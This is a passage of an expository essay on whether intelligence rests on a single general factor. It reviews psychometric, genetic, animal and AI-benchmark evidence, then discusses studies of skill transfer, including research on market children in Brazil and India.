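A factor analysis would produce a general factor with loadings of 0.89, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.55, the square roots of the shares of elements that the four tests use. Yet this mind has no general ability, only a thousand unrelated elements. About 72 of them would be used in all four tests by chance, but that number falls quickly as tests are added. With ten tests that each use half the elements, only about one element in a thousand would be used in all ten.

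Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, replies that Thomson's theory still contains a general ability, divided among the elements. Any element can contribute to any test, so Tredoux argues that each is already a small general ability, and that the share of elements a test draws on amounts to its loading, or how strongly it reflects general ability. Tests that shared elements by chance would not correlate unless those elements helped people do well on them. Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something must coordinate the elements, and that Thomson never explained what does.

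The point about coordination is good, but the rest of the reply applies to the random version and not to the 1916 dice experiment, in which no element contributed to more than half the tests. Even a pool of small all-purpose parts differs greatly from a single mechanism. Test scores cannot show which model is right because, as *Measuring mental capacity* reports, the two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different brains.

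### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's account has trouble explaining some facts. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three that critics have raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike. Some brain injuries damage one ability and spare the rest.

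Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They called this mutualism and borrowed the equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j\,x_i}{K_i}.$$

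Here $x_i$ is a child's current level in ability $i$, say vocabulary, and the left side is how fast it is growing. A higher growth rate $a_i$ makes the ability develop faster. $K_i$ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others, which depends on things like the size of the brain system behind it. The first term on the right makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at $K_i$. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$.

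They simulated a thousand people with sixteen abilities each. Every person got sixteen unrelated values of $K$, averaging 3, and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. Growth stops when each ability equals its own $K$ plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen abilities. Solving those sixteen equations together gives

$$x_i=\frac{K_i+0.2\,(K_1+K_2+\dots+K_{16})}{1.05}.$$

The average ability therefore ends up at 12 instead of 3, and every ability now includes about a fifth of the sum of all sixteen $K$ values. If one person's $K$ for vocabulary is a point higher, their vocabulary ends up 1.14 points higher and each of their other fifteen abilities 0.19 points higher. The formula implies a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and one general factor fitted them well. Van der Maas and colleagues got almost the same results in a second simulation, in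 which they removed the mutual help and made the $K$ values themselves correlate at 0.5, as they would if one underlying cause affected them all.

One might call the shared sum *g*, but unlike a common cause, it can be high for different reasons in different people. One person may have an excellent memory and another a gift for language, so two people with equal *g* need have nothing particular in common. The model also fits the finding, which theories of *g* seldom address, that test performance in the first three years of life has almost no correlation with performance at 18. In the model, final levels depend on $K$ and $M$, not on where a child starts or how fast the child's abilities grow.

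### A bottleneck in every test

Like Thomson, Kovacs and Conway attribute the correlation between tests to overlap in what the tests require, but they are more specific about what overlaps. In their process overlap theory, answering a test item requires processes specific to its domain, such as verbal or spatial ones, and also some executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, update information and hold back wrong responses. Tests from different domains require different specific processes but many of the same executive ones.

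Suppose a test-taker sees the series 2, 4, 8 and has to choose the next number from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Nearly everyone thinks of 16, which is not on the list. To find the answer, 14, they have to suppress the doubling rule and notice that the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. A puzzle made of shapes may require the same restraint, which would explain why scores on the two correlate even though one uses numbers and the other uses figures.

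For a person $p$ and an item $i$, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P=\prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{z_l}}{1+e^{z_l}},\qquad z_l=\sum_{m=1}^{C}a_{il}\,(\Theta_{plm}-b_{il}).$$

$D$ is the number of domains the item involves, with executive processes counted as one of them, and $C$ is the number of processes in each. $\Theta_{plm}$ is how good the person is at one process, $b_{il}$ is how much the item demands in that domain, and $a_{il}$ is how sharply success depends on meeting the demand. Processes within a domain add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but the probabilities for different domains multiply because the person has to meet the demands of every domain. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting an item's spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting its executive demands has a 45% chance of solving it. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%,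 while an executive chance of 80% would raise it to 72%.

Weak executive processes lower scores on all kinds of test. This would explain why tests of fluid intelligence, which depend almost entirely on executive processes, correlate almost perfectly with *g*. It would also explain why *g* accounts for more of the variance in scores among less able people, who more often fail test items because their executive processes are too weak.

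Among the theories that reject a common cause, process overlap theory is the closest to the one-mechanism view, because it holds that a small set of processes affects almost every test. One reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). But Kovacs and Conway insist that there are several executive processes and that none of them is *g*. They compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarizes income and education without causing either.

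### The case for a common cause

*g* hardly depends on which tests are used to measure it. Factors from different batteries can correlate at 0.99, provided that each battery is varied enough. This is a good argument for *g*, because a mere by-product of the tests psychologists happened to choose should change with the choice. But Thomson's model also predicts this stability, because any large and varied battery would draw on most of the pool of mental processes.

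Another kind of evidence is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same DNA differences go with higher scores on two tests. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, extracted a general factor from the genetic correlations among seven tests in UK Biobank, a database of half a million British adults. This factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in a test, with a range of 9% to 95%. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language from studies of children and young adults. Across all twelve tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.45, and the general factor accounted for 47% of the genetic variance.

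So good schools and attentive parents don't fully explain the correlations. The genes could act through one mechanism, but the other accounts allow the same pattern. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the $K$ for memory will eventually raise every ability a little, so it will be associated with every test. Under Thomson's model, a gene that improves one element will affect all the tests that use that element. The remaining 53% of the genetic variance is specific to single tests, as one would expect if much of the machinery is separate.

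The case for *g* would be stronger if its defenders could identify a definite cause. Arthur Jensen, one of the leading *g* theorists, proposed the speed of mental operations. But in the analysis by Procopio and colleagues, reaction time had the lowest loading of the twelve tests, at 0.26, while verbal and numerical reasoning had 0.92. Another candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, but Kovacs and Conway note that this explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*. There may also be more than one cause. *More than just 1 g* uses genetic data from four large studies to argue for two general factors, one that arises from the narrower abilities and one that acts on them, though the evidence for separating them is weak.

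### Brain damage and repeated testing

The models all reproduce the same table, so researchers have looked for situations in which they would differ, such as brain damage. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, reviewed the effects of injuries confined to one area of the cortex and found that some abilities fall while others stay the same. To fit this finding, a model must allow one ability to drop without lowering the rest, and mutualism does not. Protzko and Colom find most support for Thomson's model and the bifactor model. In the bifactor model, each test depends directly on *g* and also on a narrower ability, so an injury can destroy the narrower ability alone.

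The success of Thomson's model is surprising because local deficits were one of the standard objections to it. Whether the model can explain them depends on where its elements are in the brain. If the elements for each test are scattered across the whole brain, an injury anywhere will remove a few from every test, but if they are clustered, an injury can destroy one ability and leave the others intact.

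The injuries are also stronger evidence against continuing dependence among adult abilities than against mutualism as the origin of the correlations. Lowering one $K$ in the equation does eventually lower every other ability, but the equation describes development. Abilities that depended on each other to develop in childhood may not depend on each other in adulthood.

*Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* (2020) used data from 402 patients with lasting, localized brain injuries. In these patients, *g* was statistically the same as working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and work on it), but not as any other ability. This result fits the theory of Kovacs and Conway, who draw heavily on working memory research. They also cite patients whose fluid reasoning and accumulated knowledge were not equally impaired. Damage to a programmer faculty should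 produce such cases.

A more direct prediction of mutualism is that children who are ahead in one ability should later gain more in another. Ren and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times on fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to link pieces of information. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin dispute the finding in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026). They did not have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to it.

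The original type of model again showed that better learners went on to have higher fluid intelligence, but the effect of fluid intelligence on later learning was no longer statistically significant. If learning increases later intelligence, the effect should change sign when the order of the tests is reversed. It stayed positive, which is a sign of a statistical artefact. Another standard model showed no effect in either direction. A model in which neither ability influences the other also fitted well. It assumed only that children differ in lasting ways and have good and bad days that affect both tests.

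Sorjonen and colleagues have raised similar doubts about a 2017 study of vocabulary and reasoning that is often cited in favour of mutualism. None of this shows that mutualism is false, but much of the research is too limited to settle the question. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* criticises studies of ability and school achievement for often testing children only twice, or using small or selective samples. An experiment that trained one ability and measured the effect on others would be more convincing, but it is unclear whether training carries over to other abilities at all.

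### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Even a proven common cause would not show that each person thinks with a single mechanism. If some pocket calculators are better made than others, manufacturing quality affects how well they perform every operation, even though each operation has its own circuit. The mental speed that Jensen proposed as an explanation would likewise affect many separate mental processes, and Jensen denied that *g* is itself a mental process.

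Kovacs and Conway illustrate the difference with an imaginary test-taker called John. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his mind. The correlations support this comparison between John and other people, but they don't show that he used the same ability for both tests.

Correlations between test scores can also fail to reveal a process that is essential to everyone's thinking, because everyone has enough of it. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle with coloured triangles. Nobody can solve it properly without telling the colours apart, but among people with normal sight, colour vision doesn't affect who scores well. In a group with impaired colour vision, it may explain much of the difference in scores. If all people had an equally good programmer faculty, mental tests wouldn't detect it for the same reason.

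Abilities can be correlated across people without rising together over time. People with good vocabularies tend to do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract puzzles. But average scores on Raven's have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points over half a century.

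## Do other animals and AI models show the same general factor?

Human test scores alone can hardly separate the rival explanations of *g*, because people have so much in common, including brains, schooling and language. Mice and AI models can help, because mice have no schooling and engineers choose an AI model's size and training data.

### Test batteries for animals

Researchers can't explain a test to an animal, so animal test batteries consist mostly of learning tasks. In the standard battery for mice, each mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, run a maze, tell odours apart and find its way across a pool. Researchers then correlate the scores across mice, as Spearman did across schoolboys. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews studies of this kind, and the table shows a selection of them.

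| Animals | Tasks | Variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% |
| 60 mice | 6, plus 3 control tasks | 19% |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% |
| 68 border collies | 6 | 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% |

Burkart and colleagues consider the evidence from rodents robust, with a first factor that usually accounts for 30–40% of the variation. Mice that score high on it also do better at reasoning, such as working out what an unfamiliar item stands for by ruling out the familiar ones. In one small experiment with 29 mice, training in working memory raised scores on the general factor, largely by improving attention.

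Results for great apes are mixed. One team gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and a general factor in neither. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from much the same battery and found a general factor, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The first result is hard to interpret because the children showed no general factor either. The battery may have been bad at detecting *g*, in which case it could have missed it in the chimpanzees too. Or two-year-olds may have little *g* to detect, as one would expect if abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping one another grow.

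### What 35% of the variation amounts to

These percentages sound more impressive than they are, because the first factor gets a share of the variation even when the tests have nothing in common. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first principal component, which is the usual way of extracting the factor in animal studies, accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

For five unrelated tests, that is already 20%.

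Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided the problem by averaging the correlations themselves. Across 555 pairs of measures, the mean correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. This result is nonetheless close to the earlier review's. If five tests correlate at 0.185, the first component accounts for 35% of the variance. The two ends of the interval give 27% and 43%, which covers the usual range for rodents. By the same formula, ten human tests whose first component accounts for 40–60% of the variance correlate at 0.33 to 0.56 on average. Animals therefore seem to have a general factor, but a weaker one than people do.

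Some of the studies are too small to show even that. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper on AI models, David Krakauer shuffled each column of scores thousands of times to see how large a first component chance can produce. The first component exceeded 49% of the variance in 5% of shuffles with nine subjects and six tests, and 41% in 5% of shuffles with 19 subjects and five tests. So the 44% from 11 bowerbirds could be noise, while the 38% from 241 mice is well beyond chance.

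The size of the first component also doesn't show whether the correlations are positive. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* (2020), a study of pheasants, the first component of four traits accounted for 35% of the variance, much as in mice. But it was not a general factor in Spearman's sense, because the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24 and birds that scored high on the component tended to be worse at telling visual patterns apart.

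The choice of tasks also affects whether a study finds a general factor. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) describes 31 birds tested on nine tasks. Of the 84 possible sets of six tasks, only 14 produced a single factor, so a researcher who had used just one of those sets would have reported general intelligence.

However, the measurement error that worried Spearman also lowers correlations between animal tasks. If animals' scores on each task correlate at only 0.5 from one occasion to the next, two abilities that truly correlate at 0.37 will appear to correlate at 0.185. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) points out that researchers seldom know how reliable their animal tasks are, so a low correlation may reflect imprecise measurement. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*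 (2024) reports a general factor and notes that most bird species tested so far show one. Song sparrows do not, but this may be due to measurement error, since their scores were also inconsistent from year to year.

### Boldness, motivation and age

An animal that is hungry, bold or calm may do better at every task without being cleverer. This problem is worse in the wild, where timid animals may never approach the apparatus. In mice, general activity, fear and sensory ability don't seem to explain the general factor, but willingness to explore does correlate with it. Either could influence the other. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) notes that an animal that explores more has more chances to learn, which could raise its abilities over the years. In an experiment with 69 mice that tested something close to this, repeated exposure to new surroundings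 made young mice more exploratory as adults but left their general factor unchanged. The dog study also found a common factor above several narrower abilities, but it doesn't call this factor *g* because it hasn't yet been validated.

Age, like boldness, can make scores on unrelated abilities correlate. The 30 macaques ranged from young adults to animals aged 29 or older, and the old ones scored lower on the general factor. Ageing could have weakened six unrelated abilities at once.

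Even if the factor has a common cause, that cause may be narrower than the word "general" suggests. Most animal tasks reward learning to associate one thing with another. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of a wild bird, mentions the objection that differences in this kind of learning alone could produce the whole factor. That would support the one-mechanism view for the tasks tested, but those tasks leave out most of what an animal does.

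In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so researchers cannot infer from it how animal minds work or evolved. The philosopher Marta Halina similarly argues that "intelligence" is too broad a term for detailed research on animals. It covers both a bird remembering where it hid its food and a dog walking round a fence to reach a bowl, so researchers need more specific terms to study how either animal does it.

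A narrower term that sounds like a single ability may not refer to one either. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) found no clear pattern of correlations between the various animal tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response.

### A stronger factor in AI models

Developers score and compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. An early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 language models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the benchmarks in their study correlated at 0.73 on average and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac also tried to sort the benchmarks by abilities that psychologists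 distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and quantitative knowledge, but that grouping didn't fit the data acceptably. They called the general factor "artificial general achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than fluid reasoning.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. A factor that strong implies an average correlation between benchmarks of more than 0.7, which is higher than in people and about four times the figure for animals. Haznitrama and colleagues see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

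In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses only 19 models and five benchmarks. Its first component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and the share dropped to 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time.

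The correlations in the paper depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. They range from 0.42 to 0.96 in one set of eight benchmarks, but in another set of six, a test of writing code and a test of difficult general knowledge correlate at 0.04.

There is little evidence for a decline. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% among those from the next six months, but each group has only seven models. On four benchmarks, it falls to 64% among the four most recent models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising and says a second factor may be emerging, but he found no second factor with his shuffling test in any group big enough to test.

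Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Subtraction would give nearly that result even without such a trade-off. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the factor, removing it leaves how far each score is above or below the model's own average. Those five differences always add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that do so correlate at exactly −0.25 on average.

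### How size can make unrelated skills correlate

Suppose developers build twelve language models in three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each step up in size adds 20 points to a model's typical score in both translation and arithmetic. Each model also scores ten points above or below what is typical for its size in each skill, and whether it is above or below in one skill is unrelated to whether it is above or below in the other. Each cell gives a model's translation score and then its arithmetic score.

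| Parameters | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 10 billion | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 100 billion | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

The correlation between translation and arithmetic is exactly zero among models of the same size, but 0.73 across all twelve models. If every pair among ten skills followed this pattern, a general factor would account for about three quarters of the variation, as in the study of 156 models. The match with that study depends on the made-up numbers, but the example shows that size alone could produce a factor that strong, even if each skill relied on a separate mechanism.

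Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 62 primate species in which one factor accounted for 65% of the variation in measures such as tool use, innovation and social learning. Species with bigger brains scored higher on this factor. That could be because a bigger brain has a better general mechanism, or because it has room for more and better specialized ones.

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between AI models' scores on different tests model size explains. Across 4,395 language models, scores on 19 sets of puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average correlation was still 0.48, whereas in the made-up example it would have fallen to zero.

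Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. When Kearns included size and also allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, the analysis instead gave three factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size cannot explain why the general factor broke up. These factors could also correlate with one another, and a general factor may remain in those correlations.

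The 0.48 that remained is not clear evidence of a general ability either. Kearns did not control for total training computation, and two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Many models are also trained on largely the same internet text, so if a training collection is rich in both chemistry and history, models trained on it may do well at both. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a company that works hard to raise its scores will probably raise several together.

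Benchmarks can also correlate because they resemble one another. In the two most similar sets of puzzles in Kearns's data, models had to look up the properties of penguins in a table and of coloured objects in a list, and their scores correlated at 0.93. Scores for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible and for working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. A battery made up of pairs like the first would show a much larger general factor than one made up of pairs like the second.

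### Putting every model on one scale

Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, and new ones replace them, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. The research group Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The index gives each model $m$ a single capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty, $D_b$, and a steepness, $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

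$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness, which is positive, sets how quickly scores rise above that point. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same test.

The formula assumes that a model with a higher $C$ than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark, from coding to chemistry, and any benchmark on which it does worse counts as an error in the fit. A model that excels at code and struggles with images can get the same $C$ as one with the opposite profile. When benchmarks correlate at 0.7 or more, this loses little information about the average model, and the index is a useful measure of progress. But the general factor is built into the index, so a good fit shows only that a single number summarises these benchmarks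 well, not whether the models have one general mechanism.

### Uneven abilities

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten AI models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which a player should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. On a hard version with pictures, eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1. People scored nearly full marks when given a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had such a record, and several still scored close to zero. The models' biggest improvements came from adding a description in words, even though it contained no new information. GPT-5's score, for instance, rose from 0.63 to 0.99.

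Another test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, which in people correlates so highly with *g* that researchers often use it as a substitute. In the ten models, scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average performance on standard benchmarks, so the test was far less central to their general factor than it is to human *g*. The average of the three psychological tests did correlate with the benchmarks, at 0.86. Ten models are too few to make much of either number, and newer models may well have lost these weaknesses.

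People and models also do worse on different versions of the same test. People solved 81% of the puzzles with pictures but only 43% when letters and symbols replaced the shapes, whereas models did better with text. For eight of the ten models, there was no positive relation between how hard each condition was for the model and how hard it was for people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence". They expect AI systems to combine superhuman performance in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. They regard any single scale of general intelligence as arbitrary, so they reject the idea that AI is moving up such a scale, passing animals, then ordinary people and then geniuses.

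With the Raven's scores, the arbitrary part is how much each kind of puzzle counts. A model that solved 60% of both kinds would beat people on the text puzzles and lose to them on the pictures. It would rank above people if text counted for more than about 55% of the total, and below them if text counted for less. No fact about either mind determines what the weight should be. Among language models whose scores rise and fall together on most tests, the choice of weights seldom changes the order much, so a single scale works fairly well for comparing them.

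Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI system has general intelligence. A person's good result on one test is evidence of ability on others because psychologists have measured the correlations in people. Drawing the same inference from a model's result requires separate evidence about models.

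## Do skills learned in one setting carry over to another?

To find out whether improvement at one task carries over to another, researchers have to train people on the first and test them on the second. Correlations cannot show this because they compare people with one another. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reported such experiments at a time when many schools defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind. Teachers hoped that a pupil who learned to watch for Latin endings would become more attentive in general.

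In one experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after the training, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 capitals. They improved less on these tests than on the trained task. If the practice had improved a general power of attention, the gains should have been about as large on both. Speed carried over better than accuracy. Accuracy improved most for words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, which share a letter with the trained pair.

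Another person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. Their time for a set of pages fell from 617 seconds to 431, and their errors halved. On other parts of speech, their time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and their errors rose from 15 to 50. But a different person who practised on verbs went from 15 errors to 4 on other parts of speech. Eight people who had no training got 5–14% faster just by taking three of the tests a second time, so some of the apparent transfer was only familiarity with the tests.

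Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, but concluded that practice spreads from one task to another only where the two have "identical elements", such as the letter *s* or the width of the column. In the first article of the series, they described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", which is close to the view that intelligence is a collection of specific skills. Thomson later explained correlated test scores in much the same way, by the elements that tests share.

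The theory's weakness is that almost anything can count as an element. One person who practised judging the areas of rectangles noticed that they tended to err in the same direction, and learned to correct for this with other shapes too. If correcting for a usual error counts as an element, a huge number of tasks share it, and the theory no longer rules out transfer between very different tasks.

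### Coconuts and racehorses

In 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. Acting as customers, the researchers asked the children what various purchases would cost, and the children answered 98% correctly. Later, the researchers gave them a formal test with the same numbers. The children solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the problems written as plain arithmetic.

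One 12-year-old priced four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price of three, 105, then adding 30 and 5 to reach 140. Asked to work out 35 × 4 on paper, the same child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote 200. The child had a reliable way to calculate this product but used a half-learned method when the problem was presented as it would be in school.

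Five children is a very small sample, and another study of Brazilian children found more transfer. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe (1988) reports that candy sellers who went to school used some of their street methods on school problems. Their school mathematics also helped them sell candy to a limited extent.

In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker studied 30 men who regularly went to a racetrack. Fourteen were experts, meaning they could predict the final odds very well from the published facts about the horses. Their average IQ was about 100, almost the same as that of the other sixteen. Yet the experts' predictions implied complex reasoning, in which the importance of one fact about a horse depended on several others. Some experts with low IQs used more complex reasoning than non-experts with high IQs.

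Critics soon disputed the conclusion that IQ has little to do with such skills. Hunt (2011) uses the racetrack study in *What Use Is Intelligence?* as an example of research with too few participants to detect anything but a large relationship. If the true correlation between IQ and skill were 0.3, a study of 30 people would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

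Selection is another problem. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes the objection that studies of experts leave out most of the population and can therefore hide a link between ability and skill. The racegoers' IQs varied a good deal, but the sample excluded people who had tried to make sense of the racing pages and given up. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, point out that cognitive ability still predicts job performance after long experience. Hunt (1995) noted that some writers who had played down IQ had since recanted, and cited a 1994 article that Ceci co-wrote. The racetrack study shows that a person can learn to reason in complex ways about one subject without a high IQ, but it can't show that IQ makes no difference to how easily people learn to do so.

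### Arithmetic in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi

In 2025, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made the Brazilian comparison on a far larger scale in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with almost no experience of selling.

In Kolkata, researchers posing as shoppers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then ask for the total and hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the price of each item (16 and 21 rupees), the total (37) and the change (163). Over three such purchases, 95%, 97% and 98% of the children were right by the second try, and most of them did the sums in their heads.

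The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on paper, although just 13% had left school before finishing the grade that teaches it. The 400 working children in Delhi did as well at selling (96–99%) as those in Kolkata, but even worse at written division (15%).

Banerjee and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. Reading the problems aloud did not help. Only 3% of the Kolkata children and 11% of the Delhi children solved division problems that way. Children paid 10 rupees for each right answer did no better than children paid a fixed amount. Encouragement made the children less stressed but no more accurate.

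Memorised prices can't explain the children's success at selling either. Such prices were of little use for the unusual quantities, and the children could also handle imaginary sales. In Delhi, 96% gave the right amount for something they sold at its usual price, and 88% did when the price changed. This fell to 69% when a second item was added at a new price, and to 61% when two items were sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. In Kolkata, 52% were right when the goods and prices were all different from the child's own. The skill therefore carried over to new sales, with some loss of accuracy. Part of the loss may have come from harder calculations rather than unfamiliarity, because the largest drop in Delhi came when the second item added more steps.

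The contrast between 95% and 32% exaggerates how much the setting matters. Selling vegetables takes multiplication, addition and subtraction but rarely long division, so a child who fails at division may simply not have learned it. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because every seller gives change, and about half the children in each city passed the written subtraction test. The marking also differed, because in Delhi the researchers accepted market answers rounded to a nearby multiple of five, as shopkeepers customarily do.

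A later experiment in Delhi avoided these problems. The researchers gave children additions and multiplications with the same numbers, randomly presented either as bare arithmetic or as questions about concrete things. Working children got 72% of the concrete questions right and 64% of the bare arithmetic. Schoolchildren did better on the bare arithmetic, getting 78% right compared with 73% of the concrete questions. The setting made a real difference in both groups, but it was less than ten percentage points.

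### Which problem could only 1% solve?

The schoolchildren's results are harder to interpret because they varied greatly with the conditions. The table compares the two groups in Delhi. The first three rows come from one round of testing, and the rest come from a later round with different children.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, real for workers and pretend for schoolchildren, who could use paper | 96–99% | 51–69% |
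| Imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Sales, real for workers and pretend for schoolchildren, who had a time limit and no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Subtraction and division read aloud, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a shopping trip, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 1% of schoolchildren could solve an applied market problem that more than a third of working children solved. In this problem, shown in the last row, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where peas are 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes are 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the child has to work out how much money is left. The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so the answer is 137 rupees.

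Schoolchildren often meet word problems like this one, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the result. But these children had to solve it in their heads. With paper and no time limit, another group of Delhi schoolchildren had solved 96% of the imaginary sales, including some with two goods. The 1% is therefore better evidence about mental arithmetic than about whether schoolchildren can apply what they know to shopping.

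The children's written work shows why they needed paper. On average, each child wrote 102 numbers and 22 operations. Some turned 24 × 8 into a sum of eight 24s, and others made tally marks and counted them. These methods work with enough time and paper, but not for mental arithmetic. "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it," Banerjee said in the MIT News article *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*.

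That doesn't explain the drop from 96% on imaginary sales to about 60% in the pretend market, where the children also had paper and as much time as they liked. The researchers set up this market in a classroom with plastic goods and toy money. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the children had trouble combining several steps, but they can't rule out that the novelty of the game distracted them. The researchers also didn't assign children to work or school at random. The schoolchildren in this round were on average a full grade ahead of the working children, which may account for some of their lead on the school test.

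### Programmes that try to train the whole mind

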